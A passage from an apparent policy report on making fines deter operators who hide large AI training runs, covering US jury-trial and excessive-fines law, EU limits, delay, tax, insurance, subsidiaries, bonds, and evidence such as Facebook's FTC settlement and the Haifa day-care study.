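| Could the agency collect without a court? | Yes, for example from wages | No |
| Could a jury reconsider the violation before payment? | No | Yes |
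| Did unpaid orders carry interest or a late penalty? | Not discussed | No |
| Could the agency hold an unpaid order against the company? | Not discussed | No |
| Result | Unconstitutional | Constitutional |

### What a non-binding order costs the regulator

The FCC can still use its procedure, but it has lost most of its leverage. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the ruling left the system effectively powerless, because carriers will refuse to pay and the FCC lacks the resources to bring every case. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) is more cautious and predicts that some companies will keep paying, because trials are expensive and an unpaid order can hurt a company's reputation.

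That restraint would probably disappear with a fine as large as $2.64 billion, the base penalty proposed for the undeclared run. Even a $50 million trial would be worthwhile if it improved the operator's chance of escaping the fine by two percentage points. The operator would also keep the money during the case, and at a 10% return, $2.64 billion earns about $1.2 billion in four years.

The regulator also loses control over which cases go ahead. The Department of Justice has five years from an FCC order to sue, but it can decline. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement* notes that the department carries the burden of proof at trial and had not issued a formal policy on such cases after the ruling. Suppose a compute regulator could prove 25% of hidden runs, but the department sued over only half of them. The chance of a fine would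 fall to 12.5%, and the fine needed to deter the undeclared run would double to $4.8 billion, above the proposed $4.4 billion cap.

Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed that FCC orders should not bind anyone in the future. But he thought AT&T and Verizon had reasonably believed they had to pay, because the orders required payment within 30 days. When they paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a collection suit. The majority did not decide whether the two companies could get their money back.

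### Which compute fines might avoid a jury

In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court left in place its older decision in *Atlas Roofing*, which let a federal agency impose workplace safety fines without a jury. The Court distinguished those workplace rules because they resembled "a detailed building code" and had no roots in the common law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), appeals courts have since applied the same reasoning to rules on carrying hazardous materials by air and to nursing home standards. In the nursing home case, the court noted that the agency could impose a penalty even when no resident had suffered harm.

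A duty to declare training runs above a stated size looks similar, because it is technical and new, and an operator can breach it without injuring anyone. But the worst violations are the hardest to fit into this exception. The proposed top severity level covers runs that an operator deliberately concealed, and proving that looks much like proving fraud.

Courts also disagree about how wide the exception is. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had to go to court to fine a seller of unauthorised vapes, because the case resembled old claims over the sale of bad food and wine. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, which has some of the largest AI sites, including Stargate's at Abilene. In March 2026 it also held that the Federal Trade Commission could not ban deceptive advertising through an in-house order, even though no fine was involved. An operator might use that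 ruling to challenge a suspension order, although breaching a technical licence condition is less like fraud than deceptive advertising is.

The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Sun Valley*, a case about a farm's treatment of foreign workers, which may clarify the exception. Until it does, a legislature should assume that large compute fines need a jury. It has three main ways to provide one:

- Copy the FCC. The regulator investigates and issues a non-binding order, and the Department of Justice sues if the operator refuses to pay.
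- Let the operator choose between an agency hearing and a court. A law on nuclear safety at Department of Energy contractors already offers such a choice, which the contractor must make within 30 days.
- Give the regulator its own lawyers and let it sue directly.

Direct suits work best for computing facilities because an agency doesn't have to spend what might be years on an order the operator can ignore, and because another department can't quietly drop the case. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether a defendant broke the Clean Water Act, but that a judge may set the penalty. Once a jury had found a violation, the judge, rather than the jury, could therefore estimate the gain from a hidden run and the chance of detection.

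### The NRC's own procedure

The NRC's penalty procedure, set out in eCFR's *§ 2.205 Civil penalties*, has four stages:

1. The agency sends a notice describing the violation and proposing a penalty.
2. The licensee has 20 days to pay or answer, unless the notice sets a different period.
3. After considering an answer, the agency drops, reduces or imposes the penalty. The licensee then normally has 20 days to request a hearing within the agency.
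4. If the licensee still owes a penalty ten days after the final order or the end of the time for requesting a hearing, the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, only the Attorney General can settle or reduce a penalty after the NRC refers it for collection. The law does not specify whether the court must hear the case afresh. In *US Nuclear Reg. Com'n v. Radiation Tech., Inc* (1981), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey decided that it must. The NRC had imposed $4,050 in penalties on a company that used radioactive cobalt, partly because unauthorised staff had handled the material. The judge ordered the company to pay some of the penalties without a trial. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum Opinion for the General Counsel, Department of the Air Force* (1989) called this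 the only reported case on the NRC's penalty provisions.

The NRC's procedure is close to the FCC's, so it will probably survive if other courts agree with the 1981 decision. The NRC could also argue that its rules resemble a building code. The procedure's weak point is that the nuclear statute has no equivalent of the rule against holding an unpaid FCC order against a company. The NRC counts a licensee's recent violations when it sets a new penalty, so a licensee could argue that this makes an unproven order binding in practice.

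Few NRC licensees have much reason to challenge the procedure in court, because a lawsuit could easily cost more than the fine. Morgan Lewis put the NRC's proposed penalties for all licensees combined at an average of $311,400 a year over five years. Operators would have more reason to sue a compute regulator that copied the procedure, because its fines would be large enough to make almost any lawsuit worthwhile.

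### How large a fine the US Constitution allows

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines". The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), in which Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The government wanted to keep all the money. The Supreme Court refused, 5–4, because taking the full sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. Bajakajian had obtained the money lawfully, his failure to report it caused little harm, and the recommended fine was at most $5,000.

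The reference operator would rely on this case, since its offence is also a failure to report, and would add that the run hurt nobody. The regulator's best reply is that Bajakajian had a right to take the cash abroad once he reported it, while the operator may have had no right to sell the model before a review. The government sought about 71 times the recommended fine from Bajakajian, whereas $2.64 billion is 4.4 times the operator's gain. Courts give weight to the legislature's view of how serious an offence is, so the legislature should explain in a compute law why concealment is dangerous and how it derived the fine from the gain and the chance of detection.

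The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, a question it left open in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal* (1989). Colorado's highest court decided in *Dami Hospitality* (2019) that it does. The company, a motel owner, had accumulated $841,200 in daily fines for lacking workers' compensation insurance. The court compared each daily fine, rather than the total, with the offence. If other courts did the same, a $2 million daily fine for not declaring a run would be easier to defend than the $1.46 billion it reaches after two years. A compute regulator should still plan for judges who look at the total.

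Companies are also entitled to fair notice of what the law forbids. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's action against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the agency had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. A compute law therefore needs a precise definition of a training run. If the definition left unclear whether later fine-tuning counts towards the declaration threshold, an operator that left it out could escape the fine. Publishing the penalty formula in advance would also help operators know what they risk.

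### Limits in the European Union

A fine above the violator's gain can pass the EU's proportionality test. The European Commission's 2006 antitrust guidelines allow the Commission to raise a fine above the illegal gain. But they do not require it to divide the gain by the probability of detection, and a court might object to a multiplier of 20. A multiplier of four, with published reasons, would be easier to defend.

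The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the Court of Justice applies this to companies and to heavy administrative fines. Italy fined Volkswagen €5 million over its rigged diesel emissions tests, and Germany later fined it €1 billion. The German fine became final first, so the Court held in *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023) that the Italian fine could not stand if both concerned the same facts. An operator facing a huge fine in one country might therefore quickly accept a small one in another, then claim that the rule bars the larger fine.

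In *bpost* (2022), a case about a Belgian postal company, the Court accepted that two authorities can take action against the same conduct for different purposes if the law makes the overlap foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties are proportionate. A compute regulator should therefore agree early with data protection and AI authorities on which of them will take a case.

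Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a provider of general-purpose AI models. The power to increase fines should discourage hopeless appeals, but EU courts rarely use the equivalent power in competition cases, so a large company risks little by appealing.

### Deadlines for acting

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure for fining model providers. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Any investigative step, such as a request for documents or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten. Time spent in the Court of Justice does not count.

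Suppose a provider's breach ended in January 2027 and the Commission first asked for documents in January 2031. The Commission would have until January 2036 to impose a fine, and further steps could extend that to January 2037. Once the fine was final, the Commission would have another five years to enforce it, not counting any time it allowed the provider to pay.

The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's documents without redactions, under confidentiality terms. The process could still take a long time if the provider contests every confidentiality claim.

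The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach. Such a power would be valuable against a hidden run. If a regulator blocked the new model ten days after launch, the reference operator would have earned only $100 million of its expected $600 million.

The general US deadline for penalty suits is also five years, but in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court held that the five years start when the violation occurs, even if the violator conceals it. Investigative steps do not restart the clock. A US compute law should therefore set its own deadline, because otherwise operators could escape a fine by hiding a run for five years.

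### What regulators actually collect

Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed about €4 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to the end of 2025 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Most of the rest was under appeal. Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and a company that appeals does not have to pay until the appeal is decided. The collection rate may rise sharply if the regulator wins its cases.

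A company fined by the European Commission for breaking competition law normally has three months to pay or provide a bank guarantee, even if it appeals. This protects the public if the company runs out of money during the appeal, and a company that wins gets its money back. Intel paid a €1.06 billion fine in 2009 and was refunded after a court annulled the decision in 2022.

Large contested cases take many years under either approach.

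| Case | When the conduct took place | Fine | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, European Commission | 2002–2007 | 2009 | Top court confirmed the annulment in 2024 |
| Google Shopping, European Commission | From 2008 | 2017 | Top court upheld the fine in 2024 |
| Amazon, Luxembourg | Complaint filed in 2018 | 2021 | Lower court upheld the fine in 2025; Amazon appealed |
| AT&T, FCC | Abuses revealed in 2018 | 2024, paid the same year | Supreme Court ruled in 2026; refund unsettled |

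These are some of the most heavily contested fines anywhere, and ordinary cases finish sooner. But a multibillion-dollar compute fine would also be heavily contested, so assuming only four years between the violation and payment is fairly optimistic.

### What delay does to deterrence

An operator that can earn 10% a year on its money needs only $68 million today to cover a $100 million fine due in four years. The fine must therefore be about 46% larger to deter equally. If r is the yearly return and t is the number of years between the gain and the payment, the fine has to satisfy

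F > G × (1 + r)^t / p

| Years until payment | Present value of a fine | Increase needed | Fine needed for the undeclared run at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None | $2.4 billion |
| 1 | 91% | 10% | $2.64 billion |
| 2 | 83% | 21% | $2.9 billion |
| 4 | 68% | 46% | $3.5 billion |
| 7 | 51% | 95% | $4.7 billion |
| 10 | 39% | 159% | $6.2 billion |

The proposed base penalty of $2.64 billion would stop deterring the run if payment were delayed by one year. After a four-year delay, its present value would be $1.8 billion, and at a 25% chance of detection the expected penalty would be $451 million, below the $600 million gain. Even a fine at the $4.4 billion cap would stop deterring the run after a delay of about six years and four months. Delay weakens the fine more for companies that borrow at high rates. At 16%, a fine due in four years is worth 55% of its face value.

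Charging interest from the date of the violation is better than raising every fine by 46%, because it adjusts automatically to the length of the case. The interest rate has to be close to the operator's rate of return. If interest were 4% and the operator earned 10%, a fine paid after four years would still lose 20% of its value. The cap on fines should also exclude interest. Otherwise, a $2.64 billion fine growing at 10% a year would reach the $4.4 billion cap in less than five and a half years, and further delay would cost the operator nothing.

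*FCC v. AT&T* makes it harder to charge interest on a regulator's order before the final court decision. The absence of interest was one reason the Court treated FCC orders as non-binding, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could ensure no interest accrues on an order during that period. A law could probably avoid the problem by requiring the judge to include the time value of the gain when setting the penalty after trial. The operator would then owe nothing extra for ignoring the regulator's order, but it would not profit from the delay if it lost.

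### Tax and insurance

Section 162(f) of the US Internal Revenue Code generally stops companies from deducting fines from their taxable income. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so a deductible fine of $2.4 billion would cost the operator about $1.9 billion after tax. The main exception covers money that repairs harm or brings the company into compliance, provided the settlement or court order identifies it as such. If a settlement labelled $800 million of the fine as spending on compliance and that part qualified, the operator would save $168 million in tax. A regulator should therefore state in every settlement that the fine is not deductible. It should take the same care with disgorgement of the kind at issue in *Sripetch*, because money that goes to victims can qualify for the exception.

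The rule against deducting the fine also gives the regulator a margin if the $600 million gain is taxable. After tax at 21%, the operator would keep $474 million, and at a 25% chance of detection a fine of about $1.9 billion would offset that gain. But a group that records its profits in a low-tax country would pay less tax, so the regulator should not count on this margin.

Insurance can weaken a fine much more. Suppose one operator in ten hides a run, and insurers cannot tell which. An operator that hides a run has a 25% chance of a $2.4 billion fine, so its expected fine is $600 million, which averages to $60 million across all operators. If insurers charged every operator that average as a premium, one that hid a run would pay $60 million instead of an expected $600 million and would make $540 million from the violation.

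Insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law bars insurance for wilful acts. Whether fines for careless breaches can be insured is less clear and varies by country, and many policies cover fines wherever the law allows it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority avoids this uncertainty by forbidding the firms it regulates to insure against its fines. A compute law could do the same while still allowing insurance for legal costs and for compensating victims.

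### Contracts that pass the fine to someone else

An operator may also recover a fine from its customers. If the reference operator's contracts let it pass on 40% of its regulatory costs, including fines, a $2.4 billion fine would cost it only $1.44 billion. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty would fall to $360 million. US utility regulators usually stop power companies from recovering fines through customers' bills, and a compute law could likewise void such terms.

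A sensible rule would forbid an operator to pass on a fine for its own deliberate or careless breach, but allow an innocent party to recover a fine from the company responsible. For example, if a tenant hides a run and the regulator fines the landlord for failing to check, a contract that makes the tenant repay the landlord puts the cost on the company that chose to hide it.

Without a contract term that allows it, an operator will find it hard to pass a fine on to its customers. It was presumably already charging what they would pay, and a fine for past conduct does not make them willing to pay more.

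### Site companies with little money

Developers often put a data center into a separate company that borrows against the building and its rental income. For example, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl control the joint venture that owns Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. These arrangements have ordinary financial purposes, but they also limit who has to pay a fine.

Suppose the reference site belonged to a subsidiary with $200 million of assets that lenders had not claimed. The government could collect at most that amount of a $2.64 billion fine, because US law does not normally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. If the profit from the undeclared run had gone to the parent, the group would keep at least $400 million even if detection were certain. In a US liquidation, fines also rank behind secured lenders and ordinary creditors, so the government might collect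 nothing.

The EU's undertaking rule raises the maximum fine in such a case, but the subsidiary may still lack the money to pay. EU competition law goes further by making a parent with decisive influence jointly liable for the fine. A US compute law would need to state the parent's liability explicitly.

### Bonds and parent guarantees

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by requiring financial security before it grants a licence, such as a parent guarantee, in which the parent company promises to pay any fine its subsidiary cannot. The NRC already accepts parent guarantees from some licensees, subject to a financial test, to ensure there is money to dismantle their facilities safely. A $4.4 billion guarantee would cost the reference operator very little, since its group takes in $100 billion a year.

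A parent company's guarantee is worth much less if the parent is financially weak or its assets are abroad. The regulator could then require a surety bond, under which a bank or insurer promises to pay the fine and then recovers the money from the operator. Unlike insurance, a bond leaves the cost with the operator as long as the operator can repay. The bank or insurer would want to examine the operator's finances, and perhaps its compliance, before taking the risk.

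Assuming the bank charges 1% a year, a $4.4 billion bond would cost $44 million annually, or about 3% of the independent site owner's $1.5 billion annual margin. A heavily indebted company might have to pay 5%, or $220 million, which is about 15% of the same margin. The bank might also demand collateral that the company had already pledged to other lenders. A legislature could accept a smaller bond from such companies, but one below $2.4 billion would not fully deter the undeclared run if the company had nothing else to lose.

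A bond requirement should be compatible with the right to a jury if it applies to every licensee and the regulator can draw on the bond only after a court judgment. An accused operator would then face no extra burden for refusing to pay before trial. The licence could also require operators to pay any final judgment within 30 days or stop running the site.

The guarantee or bond has to outlast the licence, because a group might sell or dissolve its site company three years after a hidden run and the regulator might not discover the run until the fifth year. It should stay in force until the deadline for imposing a fine has passed and any case already under way has ended.

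## When a fine is only a cost of doing business

A fine is only a cost of doing business when the operator earns more from a violation than it pays in fines. The operator can then pay every fine and keep breaking the rule, treating the fines as an expense like rent or electricity.

### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something the law forbids. A driver who feeds a parking meter is paying a price, whereas paying a fine for blocking a fire station doesn't make it legal, and the city will tow the car if it happens every day.

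A price usually rises gradually as conduct worsens, whereas a sanction jumps from nothing to a large sum as soon as an operator breaks the rule. If a licence required an operator to spend $10 million a year on security, one that spent $9.9 million would owe a small sum under a price, for the slightly higher risk, but might owe $67 million under a sanction. The jump makes the exact size of a sanction less important, since an operator that saves $100,000 by falling short has reason to obey whether the fine is $5 million or $67 million. A mistake in a price changes what every operator near the required standard does. Cooter therefore favoured prices where officials can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is right, and sanctions where they know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm.

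A price is a good way to control peak electricity use. Suppose each megawatt-hour that a data center draws on a hot evening costs other users $300, because the grid company must start expensive old plants. Postponing work costs one operator $100 per megawatt-hour and another $1,000. If the charge is $300, the first operator waits and the second pays. A ban would make the second operator give up $1,000 to save other users $300. Living Economics, a teaching website, notes that prices work particularly well when the costs of complying differ this much.

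A fine that operators can treat as a price is a poor way to enforce the duty to declare a training run. The regulator knows it wants a declaration before training starts, but it would struggle to set the price, because estimates of the expected harm from a hidden run can differ by a factor of 100. Operators would also pay to skip the review for the runs they expected to give them the biggest commercial lead, and those runs would tend to produce the most capable models, which the regulator most needs to see.

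An operator in a hurry could instead pay for a faster review. If spending $5 million on extra staff shortened the review from 60 days to 40, the reference operator would gain $200 million from the earlier launch, and the regulator would still examine the model.

De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, discusses the law professor Alex Raskolnikov's later version of Cooter's distinction, which sorts acts by whether they are inefficient in themselves and calls the worst "irredeemably inefficient". By that standard, a large training run may well be worth its risks, but hiding one is inefficient because the operator could have done the same work openly, unless the regulator would have wrongly refused it.

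### The break-even test

A calculating company treats a fine as a price or a sanction depending on the gain and the chance of detection, whatever the law calls it. The break-even detection probability is the chance of detection at which the expected fine equals the gain. The table gives this probability for the undeclared run, which gains the operator $600 million, under the main kinds of cap and daily rate. The last column assumes that the operator earns 10% a year on the gain and pays the fine four years later, so the expected fine must exceed $878 million to deter it.

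| Rule | Largest fine for the run | Break-even, paid at once | Break-even, paid after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $1 million | $1 million | None | None |
| $1 million a day | $60 million | None | None |
| $10 million a day | $600 million | 100% | None |
| 5% of daily turnover | $822 million | 73% | None |
| 3% of annual turnover | $3 billion | 20% | 29% |
| 4% of annual turnover | $4 billion | 15% | 22% |
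| 10% of the site's replacement cost | $4.4 billion | 14% | 20% |
| 7% of annual turnover | $7 billion | 8.6% | 13% |

"None" means that the operator profits even if the regulator is certain to catch it. This is true of both the $1 million cap and the rate of $1 million a day, so either fine would be only a very small cost of doing business for the operator of the undeclared run.

After a four-year delay, the 3% cap is too low to deter operators even if the regulator catches a quarter of hidden runs. If it catches only 15%, the 7% cap is the only one that still deters them.

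These figures also apply only if the regulator imposes the maximum fine. Ireland's record fine on Meta was a little over a quarter of the maximum. A quarter of a 4% cap would be $1 billion for the reference operator, and the break-even probability would rise from 15% to 60%. A regulator testing its own regime should use the fine it expects to impose.

A fine large enough to deter one breach may be only a cost of doing business for another. A $60 million fine would deter an operator from underspending on security by $10 million if the chance of detection were above 17%. The same fine would recover only a tenth of the gain from the undeclared run.

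### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can act as a price is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait when they were late. After counting late pickups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, at six randomly chosen centers for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

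| Average late pickups per center each week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centers | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that parents came to see late pickup as a service rather than a favour, so they no longer felt guilty about using it. The other is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps feared that the center would exclude their child. Once the fine was introduced, they concluded that nothing worse was likely.

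Gneezy and Rustichini's daycare experiment is weak evidence about companies. The fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee and cost less than an hour of babysitting. Parents knew that the teacher would notice if they were late, so the experiment did not test how people respond when they might not be caught. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Lateness fell, rather than rose, when a French city began fining late parents. The city set higher fines for longer delays and higher family incomes, explained how lateness affected the staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort.

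The second explanation applies to companies better than the first. An operator that does not know how a new regulator will react may obey out of caution. If the regulator first responds to a hidden run with only a $1 million fine, every operator learns that the risk was small, just as the parents, who had feared something worse, learned that the centers were lenient. The paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied reacted in the opposite way, apparently because a fine convinced them that the regulator was serious.

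### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

A company can also treat a very large fine as a cost of doing business if the violation was worth even more. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred Facebook from misleading users about their privacy. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order (FTC, 2019). The charges included letting outside apps collect data about users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings.

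Facebook's penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or 33 days' worth. It was almost 20 times the largest earlier penalty for a privacy or data security violation anywhere. Polonetsky (2019), in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*, put it at more than twice the most a European regulator could have imposed under the GDPR.

Yet Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% when newspapers reported the fine. That added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook is actually richer*. Safehaven's *Investor Sentiment Unfazed By Facebook's $5 Billion Fine* reports that Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, thought the rise might mean that investors considered the violation profitable even after the fine.

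The share price is poor evidence for that conclusion. Prices move on surprises, and Advertising Law Updates' *Business Takeaways from the FTC $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook* (2019) notes that Facebook had already told investors to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion. Fortune (2019) also reported that analysts expected the charge. Investors were probably reassured by the rest of the settlement. IG's *Facebook share price rises as FTC approves record-breaking fine* (2019), a broker's note, argued that they had always worried more about restrictions on the business model than about a fine.

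A better objection is that nobody published an estimate of the gain. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, wrote that the majority cited no analysis of what Facebook had earned from the violations. He believed a careful analysis would put those earnings well above $5 billion. The FTC did estimate the gain in 2012, when Google paid $22.5 million for breaking an order. Its estimate was no more than $4 million, so the penalty was more than five times the gain and the break-even probability was at most 18%.

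Without that estimate, the size of a fine is a poor guide to whether it will deter. A fine of 9% of revenue would cost the reference operator about $9 billion, enough to deter the undeclared run even if the regulator caught only 7% of such cases. The same percentage might be small compared with the gains of a company that had built a large part of its business on the violation over several years.

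Facebook's case also shows that a company can face the same regulator repeatedly. Chopra argued that Facebook knew or should have known that its conduct broke the 2012 order, because similar conduct had led to that order. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of failing to comply fully with the 2019 settlement, which Meta denied. At a hearing in November 2024, the two sides were still arguing over the FTC's power to change the terms (FTC, 2024). Meta and TikTok have each received two of the seven largest GDPR fines.

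Repeated fines do not prove that a company has decided to pay and carry on. A firm with billions of users and dozens of products has more chances to break a rule than a small one, and more regulators watching it. Breaching the same duty again after a fine is much stronger evidence of such a decision than breaching a different duty.

### Fines that companies expect in advance

Internal documents show more directly how a company weighs fines. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the two journalists' 2025 articles on internal Meta documents about scam ads. According to one document, fines over these ads were certain, and penalties of up to $1 billion were anticipated. According to another, from November 2024, Meta's revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads was $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.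 At that rate, Meta would take in $1 billion from those ads in about 52 days.

The November document also recorded that the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulatory action. In early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Fortune (2025) adds that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams would not object.

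Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and that waiting for regulators was not company policy. The sums are revenue, not profit, and other people committed the frauds on Meta's platforms, so Meta's legal exposure was less clear than that of an operator hiding its own training run. Even so, this is unusually good evidence, because the comparison between fines and revenue comes from Meta's own documents.

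Enforcement still seems to have influenced Meta. In October 2024, executives presented a plan to concentrate the company's efforts in countries where it feared regulators would act soon. A company would behave this way if it responded to expected penalties and those penalties were too low in most places.

Meta's treatment of its advertisers illustrates Cooter's distinction. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% certainty of fraud. Suspected fraudsters below that threshold could stay but had to pay more to win an ad auction. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue afterwards. The higher charge was a price, and any suspected fraudster who could afford it could keep advertising.

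The UK government has said in a policy paper that for many of the larger companies under its existing cyber security rules, the maximum fine of £17 million can be less than the cost of complying. If compliance costs £20 million, a company saves at least £3 million by ignoring the rules, even if the regulator always catches it and imposes the maximum. The government was arguing for higher fines and gave no company's figures, but it reported that regulators also consider the maximum too low to deter violations in some sectors.

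### Whether reputation makes up the difference

A small fine might still deter a company if customers and investors punished it too. The economist Jonathan Karpoff and several colleagues measured this added punishment by subtracting legal penalties and other direct costs from the fall in a company's market value. They attribute the rest of the fall to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and investors will demand better terms from the company.

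*Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that when companies were exposed for deceiving investors with false accounts, lost reputation made up two thirds of their fall in value and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. If that ratio applied to breaches of a compute licence, a company fined $100 million would lose more than $750 million on top of the fine.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters also lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation on average. This is probably because most victims of pollution are outsiders to the firm. People who live downstream of a factory may never have bought anything from it,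 so they can't withdraw their business the way investors who have been lied to can sell their shares or refuse to lend.

A hidden training run looks more like pollution than like false accounts, because the operator deceives the regulator and exposes the public to a risk, while its customers get a new model two months early. Some customers might still leave, especially governments and banks that care about security, so the reputational loss may not be zero. It could be much larger if the operator had assured investors that it was complying with its licence, because it would then have deceived them as well. But a regulator should set the fine without counting on any reputational loss.

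Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, 1999) found no significant link between a polluter's size and the size of its legal penalty. They took this as evidence that large companies are not punished unusually lightly. But a penalty of the same dollar amount takes a smaller share of a larger company's revenue.

### Harm larger than the company

A company also has less reason to be careful when it could cause more harm than it can pay for, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could lose no more than its $100 million. It might also spend too little on running the plant safely.

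The effect is extreme for a catastrophe. Suppose an AI company worth $3 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year. The spending would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. But even if the company is liable for all the damage it causes, it can lose no more than the $3 billion it is worth, so the spending reduces its own expected loss by only $1.5 million a year.

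Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence rules, which make a company pay only if it was careless. A careful company then owes nothing, so the precaution saves it $3 million instead of $1.5 million, which is still far below $100 million.

A fine for skipping the precaution works much better, because the regulator can impose it without waiting for a disaster. If inspectors would catch the omission half the time, a fine of just over $200 million would be enough to deter the company, and the company could pay it. This is a strong reason to punish breaches of a licence rather than rely on liability for any resulting harm.

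### Gains larger than the company

Fines for breaches have the same ceiling, however, and a small company may have a great deal to gain. Let V be what the company is worth to its owners, G the gain from the violation and p the chance of detection. Suppose the regulator takes everything, including the gain, whenever it catches the company. An owner who obeys keeps V. An owner who breaks the rule keeps V + G if the regulator misses the violation, and nothing otherwise. The violation pays on average when

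(1 − p)(V + G) > V, or equivalently G > V × p / (1 − p)

At a 25% chance of detection, even confiscating the whole company fails to deter a violation if the gain is more than a third of the company's value. At a 15% chance, the threshold falls to about 18%. A company worth $1.5 billion that could earn $600 million, or 40% of its value, from an undeclared run would therefore break the rule in both cases, whatever maximum fine the law allowed. If the gain were worth more than the whole company, the regulator would need to catch more than half of all hidden runs to deter the company.

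A developer close to bankruptcy is even harder to deter. Its shares are worth almost nothing, so its owners lose little if a fine bankrupts it, and a successful model might keep it in business.

### Managers who gain before shareholders pay

At a large company, the fine may cost the people who decide to break the rule very little. Suppose an executive at the reference operator would receive a $2 million bonus for launching the new model early and holds $20 million of shares in the group, which is worth $500 billion. A $2.64 billion fine would reduce the group's value by about 0.5% and cost the executive about $106,000. At a 25% chance of detection, the executive's expected loss is $26,400, or about 1.3% of the bonus.

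Making the executive repay the bonus after a violation would remove only part of the incentive. At the same 25 percent chance of detection, the executive would expect to lose $500,000 of the $2 million. A personal penalty would have to exceed $8 million to outweigh the bonus, unless the executive also feared prison or a ruined career. The payment might also come many years later, when the executive has moved to another company.

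Personal liability for managers therefore commonly supplements fines. Facebook's settlement required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. Chopra objected that the settlement also released the company's officers and directors from liability for past violations, although the majority cited no sworn testimony from any of them. The other common supplement is licence suspension, which stops the conduct instead of charging for it and works even against a company that cannot pay.

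### The case against very large fines

Some critics thought the FTC's fine against Facebook was too large. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* compares it with the previous record for breaking this kind of FTC order, Google's $22.5 million fine, and Facebook's was 222 times as large. Like the share price, that comparison is a poor guide because it leaves out what Facebook gained from the violation, although large fines can do real damage.

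Large fines can deter lawful work. Suppose an operator plans a run just below the size it must declare, and estimates a 2% chance that the regulator will wrongly place the run above the threshold and impose a $2.64 billion fine. The expected cost is about $53 million, so the operator would cancel a lawful run worth $40 million. It might instead declare every small run as a precaution, leaving the regulator with thousands of declarations to read. A clear threshold and a quick way to get a ruling in advance would reduce both problems without lowering the fine for deliberate concealment.

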